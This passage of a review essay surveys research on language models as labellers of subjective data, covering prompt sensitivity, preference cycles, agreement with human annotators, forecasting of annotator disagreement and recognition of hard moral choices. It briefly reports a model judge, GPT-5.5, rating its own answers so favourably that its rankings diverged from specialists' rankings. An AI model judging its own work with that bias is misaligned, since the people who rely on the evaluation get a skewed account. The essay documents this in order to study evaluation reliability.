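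These ratios don't establish that models are more sensitive than people, because the people and the models worked with different sets of designs. Llama 3.1 8B's extreme reaction to batching probably also raised the models' figures. There is firmer evidence that the same change can push people and models in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Testing a questionnaire on people therefore won't reliably show how a model will respond to it.

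Reiter and colleagues also conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of designs, but their results suggest that the scores can help find individual unstable labels. When a tweet whose label changed between designs was paired with one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the changed label in 93 per cent of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 71 per cent for offensive language and 81 per cent for hate speech. A good score can help a researcher decide which tweets to check, but it doesn't show how much the overall share would change under another design.

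### Preference cycles

A model's comparisons can be inconsistent with each other even if each one is fairly stable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives an example from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a preference cycle, so no ranking of the three people fits them all.

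A model with a single ranking could still produce a cycle if random error reversed a few of its comparisons. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested whether any single noisy ranking could explain the results. They gave seven models four sets of 50 items and asked them to compare every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and presenting the items in both orders. Two sets called for a subjective judgement (whom to sacrifice, and which joke is funnier) and two had correct answers (which city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life).

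Chawla and colleagues start by assuming that every item has a fixed score, that each comparison adds independent noise to both scores, and that the item with the higher total wins. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time. A should then beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A is at least as far ahead of C as B is. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three items and compared the result with simulations of a single noisy ranking.

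The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every model on every task, even with the wording and order held fixed. Some were tiny, such as Qwen 3.6's on city populations, but a single ranking with independent noise does not fully describe any of the models.

Brocai and Becker's study seems to conflict with this, since they found no complete cycles in any of their 12 sets of results. They treated a pair as a tie if the model's choice changed when the texts were swapped. Most of the inconsistencies they found had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". The improved legal career, the musical career and the original legal career fit the same pattern, but the likely cause in Brocai and Becker's results is that the model could not separate texts of similar quality. Both studies can be right, because treating reversals as ties hides weak preferences that Chawla and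 colleagues' test would count.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from several rankings, each internally consistent. Together, these rankings can produce a cycle, as in an old puzzle about voting. Suppose a third of the choices follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

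Their mixture model gives the probability that item i beats item j as

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))].

Here k numbers the rankings, and π_k is the share of choices that follow ranking k. Item i has score θ_ik in that ranking, and a bigger gap between two items' scores makes the choice between them more predictable. The share of those choices that amount to a coin flip is α_k. With one ranking and no coin flips, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking.

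The table gives the effective number of rankings for each language model, which accounts for how common each ranking is. Two equally common rankings count as 2, but two with a 90 to 10 split count as 1.4. An asterisk means that the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Language model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 4.1 | 3.0 |
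| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0* | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The procedure allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate on artificial data that really had five, so the values close to 5 are especially uncertain. To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

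### Plural values or plural mistakes?

A language model learns from millions of writers with incompatible values, and Chawla and colleagues think its separate rankings may reflect those values. They call the model a "parliament of thoughts". Human answers to the Moral Machine give this idea some support. The same method divided those answers into a main ranking that favours children and pregnant women, with 59 per cent of the weight, another that favours doctors and executives, with 26 per cent, and a small third one.

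The results for city populations count against this reading, because whether Denver is larger than Detroit doesn't depend on values. Four of the seven models still needed at least two rankings, and OLMo needed about twice as many for cities as for moral dilemmas. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and conclude that multiple rankings come from values in subjective tasks and from confusion in factual ones.

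But the method doesn't identify the source of the rankings it finds. Chawla and colleagues infer the source from the subject of the task, but a model could be as confused about moral dilemmas as about Denver. Gemma 3 may be, since neither of its two moral rankings matches a recognisable ethical outlook. The researchers also pooled answers from all four wordings and both orders before fitting the mixture, so some of the rankings may partly reflect the prompts.

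Multiple rankings don't fully explain the inconsistencies either. Gemma 4 needed only one ranking for the Moral Machine, but its excess shortfall was larger than that of GPT-OSS, which needed nearly four (3.3 points against 2.6, with wording and order fixed). If multiple rankings were the main cause, we would expect the reverse. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons in the same way could look like a mixture of rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning. It is therefore too early to treat the rankings as the permissible orderings in Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, or to use disagreements between them to find hard choices.

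### Repeatable but arbitrary

A model can also be consistent because it knows very little. A single ranking was enough to account for three of the seven models' answers about half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several mistaken rankings, while models with no knowledge use a single uninformative one.

A model can also be consistent because it is answering a different question from the one intended. Blumer and colleagues tested 50 wordings of "Which do you prefer?" and measured what share of comparisons contradicted the best overall ranking they could find. The share was a third when they asked which of two numbers the model "personally" fancied, but only 0.2 per cent when they asked which it would "put first". The second wording apparently led the model to simply sort the numbers, so it no longer measured a preference.

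A model can label consistently by following an irrelevant rule. For example, a model that always gave the kidney to the patient whose surname came first alphabetically would pass most of the tests in this section, because its label would stay the same across repeated runs, either order of the patients and any wording of the question. Changing the patients' names would expose the rule, but a researcher would have to think of testing that.

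## How well do model labels match human labels on subjective tasks?

A labeller that follows an arbitrary rule can be perfectly consistent, but its labels will soon differ noticeably from people's. Judging how well a model's labels match human ones requires knowing how much the model agrees with people and how much people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and a person is poor if two people reach 0.8 with each other, and good if they reach only 0.3.

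### Verdicts under written rules

Nakamura and colleagues measured how well three human coders agreed with each other and with 13 models on 14 yes-or-no political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their alpha with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Medium-sized open models did about as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

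The human coders were a modest standard for comparison because they had no training in the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues say members of a trained team would probably agree with each other more.

The models disagreed with each other over much the same texts as the coders did. Two models picked at random gave different labels to about 8 per cent of the texts on which the coders were unanimous, and to about 25 per cent of the texts on which they disagreed. Where two coders disagreed, a model matched the third about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 89 per cent where the two agreed. Some drop is inevitable, because with only two labels the third coder must match exactly one of the two who disagree, so those two match the third only half the time on average. The models did better than that, perhaps because "no" is the safer guess when few texts get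 a "yes".

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence when a model disagrees. This is reasonable when both apply the same written rule, which may be as unclear to a person as to a model. Their clearer codebook, for example, raised the coders' alpha on one task from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. The conclusion is less convincing for a question such as whether a joke is funny, because there we are trying to measure the human reaction itself.

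Some rules still leave a lot to interpretation. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students per talk. The students decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed the speaker's feelings, judged somebody's conduct or character, or assessed the quality of a thing. One student read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as assessing a thing, and another read it as judging people. A senior linguist labelled 440 of the sentences as a standard for three models. The table gives the average alpha.

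| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Feelings | Conduct | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 30B and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three finer categories, every model agreed with the linguist more than the students did. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the second row also counts the students' disagreements with each other. The linguist's labels are also only one person's judgements on a task where trained people rarely agree. Imamovic and colleagues consider neither the students' labels nor the models' reliable enough to train a classifier.

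The models were also biased towards labelling sentences as feelings. They identified 84 to 90 per cent of the sentences that the linguist had marked as expressing feelings, but only 16 to 22 per cent of those marked as judging conduct. They labelled many of the rest as feelings.

Experts can disagree as much as students. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts chose the same report 58 per cent of the time, while a model judge matched an individual expert 68 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judge runs from 54 to 80 per cent, so the judge may agree with experts no more often than they agree with each other.

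### Models that agree with each other

Models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares judges of replies to hateful posts. When the judges assessed which reply was more coherent, one model, OLMo 2 32B, had an average kappa of 0.72 with other large models but 0.21 with human experts. A researcher who used three such models as a panel would get consistent labels that often differed from the experts' labels.

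A model may also favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and leading models compared the same anonymised answers to doctors' questions. The model judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but ranked the rest differently and reported wider margins of victory. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so favourably that its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.2, where −1 would be the reverse order).

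### Creative writing without the mistakes

Many comparisons of two answers are easy because one contains a factual error or ignores the instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset designed to remove such differences. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, all written by language models. The researchers first discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or obvious departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the texts didn't differ greatly in length.

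The 14 language models from 2025 tested as judges chose the preferred text 53.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Doubao 1.5 Pro scored highest on the English pairs, at 68.7 per cent. Models that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage.

Developers train reward models on human preferences, then use them to train chatbots. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7 per cent. Three that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65 per cent, and one of those reached 81.8 per cent on the English pairs. The researchers contrast the 52.7 per cent with the 95 per cent that reward models have scored on RewardBench, where answers differ in safety, accuracy and how well they follow instructions. They infer that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. This is plausible, but the two collections also differ in subject and difficulty.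 A cleaner test would be to put mistakes back into the rejected texts of the same pairs and measure how much the scores rise.

It is also unclear how well a person would do. Since at least two of the three annotators had to agree, members of the panel match the recorded preference at least two-thirds of the time on average. Someone from outside the panel would probably match it less often, so 68.7 per cent may not be far below human performance.

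Some of the low scores are too low to be explained by guessing. OpenAI's o3 chose the preferred text in only 42 per cent of the 600 Chinese pairs, which would hardly ever happen by chance, so it must have had some fairly consistent tendency that ran against the annotators' taste. Three models from different companies each scored 17.4 per cent on English scripts. There were only about two dozen such pairs, but the models seem to have had a common preference that the annotators did not share.

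*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little agreement between human and model ratings of stories written by people. The correlations were weak for every quality rated, and the one for surprise was 0.01.

### Measuring a forecast

A single label can't represent divided opinion, so a fairer test of how well a model predicts disagreement is to compare its predicted share of readers choosing each label with the actual share. Suppose 60 per cent of readers call the cycle-lane comment toxic and a model predicts 90 per cent. There are several ways to measure the difference.

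The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute gaps for every label. In this example, it is |0.9 − 0.6| for "toxic" plus |0.1 − 0.4| for "not toxic", or 0.6. With two labels, it is always twice the error in either label's share. The squared error, often called the Brier score, is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

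The human shares p are 0.6 and 0.4, the forecast q is 0.9 and 0.1, and the average m is 0.75 and 0.25. The two sums are 0.078 and 0.105, and the divergence is their average, about 0.09. It ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when no label has a positive share in both p and q.

| Forecast of "toxic" (actual share 60%) | Manhattan | Squared error | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
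| 90% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The 40 per cent forecast is the closest on every measure, although it predicts the wrong majority. A label of "toxic" with no percentage is equivalent to the last row.

Ni and colleagues also use variance correlation. The variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes labels, and it is highest when people split evenly. If a model's variance is high on the same items as people's, the correlation is high, and the model is useful for finding contested items. But a 40 per cent share of yes labels has the same variance as a 60 per cent share, so the correlation can be high even when the model predicts the wrong majority.

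A measure of the distance between forecast and real ratings on a scale should take the order of the ratings into account. If everybody rates a reply 6 for sarcasm, a forecast of 5 should count as closer than a forecast of 1. The Wasserstein distance does this because it measures how far the forecast ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

### Three ways to get a forecast from a model

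One method is to read the model's probabilities directly. The prompt lists the possible labels as letters, and the researcher reads the probability of each letter at the start of the answer, as *System1-Arena* (2026) does for open models. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities for their models, but a researcher can still estimate them by running the prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten runs, so its estimates for those models could only be multiples of 10 per cent.

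Both methods use a model's uncertainty about one answer to predict how people's answers will split, so a model whose confidence in the majority label is close to 100% will seem to predict that nearly everyone chooses that label.

The remaining method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each label. Ni and colleagues compared this with sampling in 120 matched tests on hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the items people disagreed about most, the stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 98 per cent of the tests. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label.

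The wording of the prompts put sampling at a disadvantage in this comparison. Ni and colleagues asked the model ten times for the most likely human label. A model that always knew the majority label would give the same answer every time, so following the instructions would make it bad at predicting how human labels were split. Ni and colleagues didn't test token probabilities, which earlier work by Meister and colleagues had found ineffective.

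Repeated sampling also matches the distribution of human labels poorly when the prompt asks only for a label. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four models 40 times each for the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, choosing from 28 categories. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the distribution of human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59. Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest reduced GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from 0.58 to 0.55.

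The models diverged from the human labels even when all the annotators had chosen the same emotion for a comment, with divergence between 0.31 and 0.56. They did best with emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude and love, and worst with those that depend on context, such as approval and realisation. Three of the four models also greatly overestimated disapproval.

A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions had a divergence of only 0.30. The comparison may overstate the smaller model's advantage, since Inoshita and colleagues seem to have drawn their 2,000 comments from the whole collection, including the part used for training. Statistical corrections based on human labels reduced the language models' divergence by at most 14 per cent.

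The newest evidence on stated probabilities is more encouraging. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category and compared the answers with human votes. On 3,575 news sentences that people had sorted into fact, opinion or a mixture, using Sonnet's stated probabilities instead of only its most probable category reduced the divergence from human votes from 0.26 to 0.13. The reduction was smaller for hate speech, from 0.23 to 0.18 for Sonnet and from 0.29 to 0.27 for Luna.

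When people are divided, almost any forecast that spreads probability across the categories will beat a single label, so these averages don't prove that a model can identify which sentences people disagree about. Another result suggests that it can. Among the sentences a model labelled as factual, those it labelled with more confidence had also received a larger share of human votes for "factual". The same was true for opinions but not for mixtures. Wang and Li asked for the probability of a category, not the share of people who would choose it, so asking for that share might work even better.

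### Does a larger model forecast better?

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested two families of models on 300 TikTok posts connected with the 2024 state election in Saxony. They scored the models separately on questions where people agreed and questions where they didn't.

People largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, with alphas of 0.81 and 0.74. Ruiz and colleagues scored the models' labels on these two questions with F1, which penalises both missed posts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect score. The largest Qwen model scored 0.95 on the political question and 0.84 on the Saxony question, well ahead of the medium-sized one, which scored 0.83 and 0.40. The two larger Gemma models scored about the same.

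Human annotators had low agreement on whether a post was intolerant, with an alpha of only 0.48. Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the human share. The medium-sized models did best, with a squared error of 0.12 for Qwen and 0.17 for Gemma, compared with 0.20 and 0.31 for the largest models. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions also makes them overconfident.

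The pattern didn't hold for the Qwen models on two other disputed questions, about whether a post was meant as light or as thought-provoking entertainment. The largest Qwen model was the best in its family on both. The absolute scores are more worrying. On two of the three disputed questions, the largest Gemma model had a squared error above 0.25, which is the highest possible error for someone who answers "50 per cent" for every post.

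Other studies also suggest that model size helps more with predicting the majority label than with estimating how annotators split. In Ni and colleagues' tests of models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 87 per cent of settings. On the most divided items, they tended to predict the share of annotators choosing each label better in only 57 per cent. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that larger models were more confident in content moderation and further from the human labels.

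### Tests of predicting disagreement

Models can predict roughly which items people will disagree on more easily than they can predict what share of people will give each answer. *The Ghost Annotator* found that models were less certain about messages on which annotators disagreed more. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found the same for questions about court opinions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models tended to reason at greater length when people's likelihood ratings varied more, with correlations of 0.50 for Gemini 3, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relationship can be weak, though. In Inoshita and colleagues' emotion data, the correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's was only 0.20 to 0.24.

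*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted how annotators disagreed about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could also predict each annotator's label.

On the irony task, which had 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, the best entry had an average Manhattan distance of 0.42, equivalent to an error of 21 percentage points in the share of annotators who saw irony. A baseline that made the same forecast for every exchange was off by 26 points. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because an exchange had only about five annotators on average, and even a perfect forecast often misses the result from so small a panel.

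Predicting individuals' labels was harder. The winning entry got 28.9 per cent of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's labels and then added up the predictions. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*), made its predictions by showing a language model examples of the annotator's earlier labels. This approach suited the competition because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A platform that wants to predict how strangers will react doesn't have such examples.

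Small models can still compete with large ones when they have enough human labels to learn from. In the competition, one such model beat the language models on the two smallest datasets, where the same four people had labelled every item. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which can nearly reveal the label.

Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on thousands of human labels. These usually predicted the shares better than the language models did, though not for hate speech that had divided people or for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. On the most divided items in each of five datasets, the lowest average error of any language model was 16 to 18 percentage points. People split no more unevenly than 67 to 33 on these items, so always predicting 50 per cent would have been off by at most 17 points.

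A model could use reasoning to consider how different readers would react. In 70 per cent of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, asking models without special training in reasoning to think step by step improved their forecasts on the items people disagreed on most. Models with extra training on checkable problems were worse at forecasting these items, and thinking for longer did not reliably improve their forecasts.

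To find out why the specially trained models lagged behind, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary model had made different forecasts. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people with different backgrounds. Those models date from early 2025, and Wang and Li switched reasoning off, so neither study shows whether newer reasoning models have the same weakness. The weakness may come from what developers reward, since *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the same general kind of training, reinforcement learning, to teach models to state a distribution for ambiguous items.

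### Whose judgements does a model match?

A forecast can be right for a population and wrong for every group in it. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of older and younger users, and 80 per cent of the older users but only 40 per cent of the younger ones find the cycle-lane comment toxic. A forecast of 60 per cent is exactly right for the platform as a whole, but 20 points too low for the older users and 20 points too high for the younger ones. If a model forecasts 80 per cent, it is 20 points too high for the platform but exactly right for the older users.

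*The Ghost Annotator* compared models' confidence in each label with the labels given by different groups of annotators. Models of several sizes and families consistently matched some social groups less closely than others. The researchers suspect that this pattern comes from similar training texts. If so, taking a vote among several models would not remove it.

Examples of a person's judgements seem to help a model predict that person's labels much more than a description of the person does. The winning team in the competition found that an annotator's previous labels greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. This makes sense, because two women of the same age and nationality may disagree about what counts as sarcasm, and only their earlier labels would show how. Another team, which trained a smaller model, did find nationality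 and ethnicity useful.

Persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, are a popular way to produce varied answers without human labels. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* tested two types. Both produced answers that varied less than people's and were distributed differently.

Evidence about language and culture is more limited. The 14 judges of creative writing averaged about 55 per cent on the English pairs and 52 per cent on the Chinese ones, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48 per cent on the English pairs and 42 per cent on the Chinese. The two sets had different texts and annotators, so the gap may have little to do with language. The irony data covered nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but the competition ranked systems by a single score across all nine, which could hide a language in which every system did badly.

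## Can a language model tell when a choice is hard?

Much of the evidence on whether models can label how hard a choice is is indirect. Researchers give a model some way to avoid choosing and count how often the model uses it.

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas between two good options. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and can urge him to confess or keep his secret. The models had to pick an action under four versions of the prompt. To find out which values the models favoured, Yuan and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer all four times. In those, the models chose truth over loyalty about 93 per cent of the time. This is a sensible way to measure firm preferences, but it discards the dilemmas on which a model's answer changed, which may include many of the hard ones.

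### Offering the model a coin

In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option to flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients. Nine of the 14 pairs of patients differed in only one of age, drinking or number of dependents, and the other five differed in more than one. The models rarely chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

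A coin flip may seem a flippant way to allocate a kidney, so the researchers also tried replacing that option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision stayed rare with every wording. This is good evidence that these models were reluctant to leave a choice open, but weaker evidence about hard choices, because the models had no option for saying that neither patient had the better claim without the claims being equal.

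When a model flipped the coin, the reason was not clearly a conflict of values. In a variation where the models were not shown their earlier answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped it for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each always flipped it for one. A difference of a drink or two a day looks more like a near-tie than a conflict of values.

The models were also decisive about pairs of patients that divide people. Dickerson and colleagues tested models on some controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, and most models often favoured the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, while people gave more to time on the waiting list. Neither weighting is a mistake if the choice has no correct verdict, but a reader could not tell from the models' steady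 answers that the choice was contested.

One reason may be that some models followed a strict order of priority. In another experiment, the models chose between eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or in remission from cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other differences. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Either rule settles any conflict between age and drinking, so that conflict would not make the choice hard for a model that follows the rule.

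But the rules were not stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually put drinking ahead of age, but reversed the order when they could not see their earlier answers. Under the same conditions, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no rule for choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health. They picked whichever was labelled "Patient A", although someone who saw only the answers would have taken them for firm judgements.

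### Training on people's coin flips

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach four open models to be indecisive in the way people are. They trained the models on the first 30 answers from each of the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' main study, and tested how well the models predicted each person's last 10.

Before training, none of the four models ever flipped the coin. After training, they flipped it often, and Qwen-3-14B improved the most, from predicting 45 per cent of people's answers to 66 per cent. But the models' coin flips mostly didn't match people's. Across the models, they failed to predict more than 75 per cent of human coin flips, and more than 60 per cent of their own coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

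Much of the shortfall in these figures may come from the data rather than from a failure to learn when a choice is hard. A small neural network trained only on these answers correctly predicted 67 per cent of the 1,320 in the test, about ten answers more than Qwen. What Qwen had learned about illness, families and alcohol from its vast training text gave it no measurable advantage, which suggests that both models were near the limit of what can be predicted from the patients' descriptions.

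That limit could be low, because the prompts described the patients but not the person judging them, and some of these people never flipped the coin. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would flip the coin for any given pair, which was the average rate in the pilot study. A model that also flipped the coin 30 per cent of the time would miss 70 per cent of the human coin flips, and 70 per cent of its own flips would come where the person had chosen a patient. If the rate was 10 per cent for half of the pairs and 50 per cent for the rest, a model that matched the rate for each pair would still miss 57 per cent of the human flips.

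Accuracy is also a poor target for this kind of training. If 45 per cent of people choose Patient A, 25 per cent choose Patient B and 30 per cent flip the coin, the most accurate single prediction is "Patient A". A model that always made that prediction would never flip the coin, however well it could estimate how many people do.

A fairer test would ask many people about the same pairs and check whether the model flips the coin more often for pairs that leave more people undecided. Even this would test only whether the model can predict indecision, which has causes other than hard choices.

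### Offering a compromise

People who face two unattractive options often look for a third. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something of value from both sides. Sartre's student might compromise by working for the Resistance in his mother's town. The other option reframed the problem, for example by involving somebody the original options ignored. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

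Models often chose the new options, unlike the coin. How often they did so depended on who wrote the options. People wrote them for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and models chose the new options.

| Who chose | Written by people: compromise | Written by people: either new option | Written by GPT-5: compromise | Written by GPT-5: either new option |
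|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 60% | 38% | 62% |
| Average of 15 models | 26% | 41% | 52% | 82% |

The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the gap does not prove that the models were responding to GPT-5's style. But people chose the new options about equally often in both sets, so it is unlikely that the GPT-5 set had dilemmas better suited to compromise. The gap was also about as large for the openly available models as for GPT-5, so a model favouring its own writing does not fully explain it.

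Someone can choose a compromise without finding the original choice hard. A person who picks the Resistance job thinks it is no worse than either leaving or staying, but she may also think that leaving was clearly better than staying. To learn from this kind of experiment whether models recognise hard choices, we would need to know how they compared the original two options, and whether they chose the compromise more often when neither seemed better.

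The newest models that Choi and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the kidney study used older models. Later models may be more willing to leave a choice open. In Won and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to choose, but it stopped refusing when given general instructions for an AI assistant, so a refusal is not a dependable sign that a choice is hard.

### Why an optimiser cannot find a choice hard

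Some philosophers think the problem is not limited to particular models. Kangyu Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a system designed to find the best option cannot recognise that two options are incommensurable.

Wang considers the two standard ways of pursuing several goals at once, the simpler of which is to combine them into a single score. Software that plans a driverless car's path, for example, may score each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Any total is higher than, lower than or equal to any other, so this method can't rate one path as neither better than, worse than nor equal to another.

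The other method, Pareto optimisation, uses no weights. It discards an option if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that used this method to compare hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions. The researchers eliminated the rules that failed this test and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

Wang gives two reasons why the surviving options need not be hard choices. Some of them are easy to rank. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both survive, since the cake does better on taste. Others may be ties. A shopper might choose between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles survive because each has more of one fruit, whether the shopper likes them equally or cannot rank them.

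This argument is close to a proof for any system that outputs only the best-scoring option or a list of options that haven't been ruled out. It shows much less about a system that produces labels. A spam filter can have a third output, "unsure", and its developers can still train it by minimising a single measure of error. Developers could similarly train a model to minimise its mistakes in labelling choices as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "hard". The single score would then measure how good the labels are and would not have to rank the options.

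In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) accepts Chang's view that some options are on a par, and points out that all machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces success to one number. Goodman infers that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve, and gives the example that only people can commit themselves to one of several competing definitions of fairness. Goodman may be right about resolving hard choices, but an objective function does not prevent a model from learning to identify them.

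### Why language models are a separate case

Wang does not apply the argument about optimisers directly to language models. A model asked whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona is predicting text. It has no holiday to plan or money to save, so Wang thinks it is a mistake to treat it as weighing the two cities. Wang accepts that an advanced model may well produce text that describes such a choice as hard and gives reasons.

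Wang says no one has shown that language models can identify incommensurability. Studies of models' economic behaviour assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of dilemmas, including Yuan and colleagues', examine which value the model favours. Wang thinks a model's choices alone could never show that it has identified incommensurability, because the same choices can come from a tie, from uncertainty or from incommensurability.

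Wang then asks whether a model could label hard choices without facing any itself, by predicting which ones people would consider incommensurable, and concludes that it could in theory but not in practice. Records of people's choices rarely include their reasons. Most people have never encountered the concept of incommensurability, so they could not label such choices reliably. A small group of experts could, but they would not represent the public.

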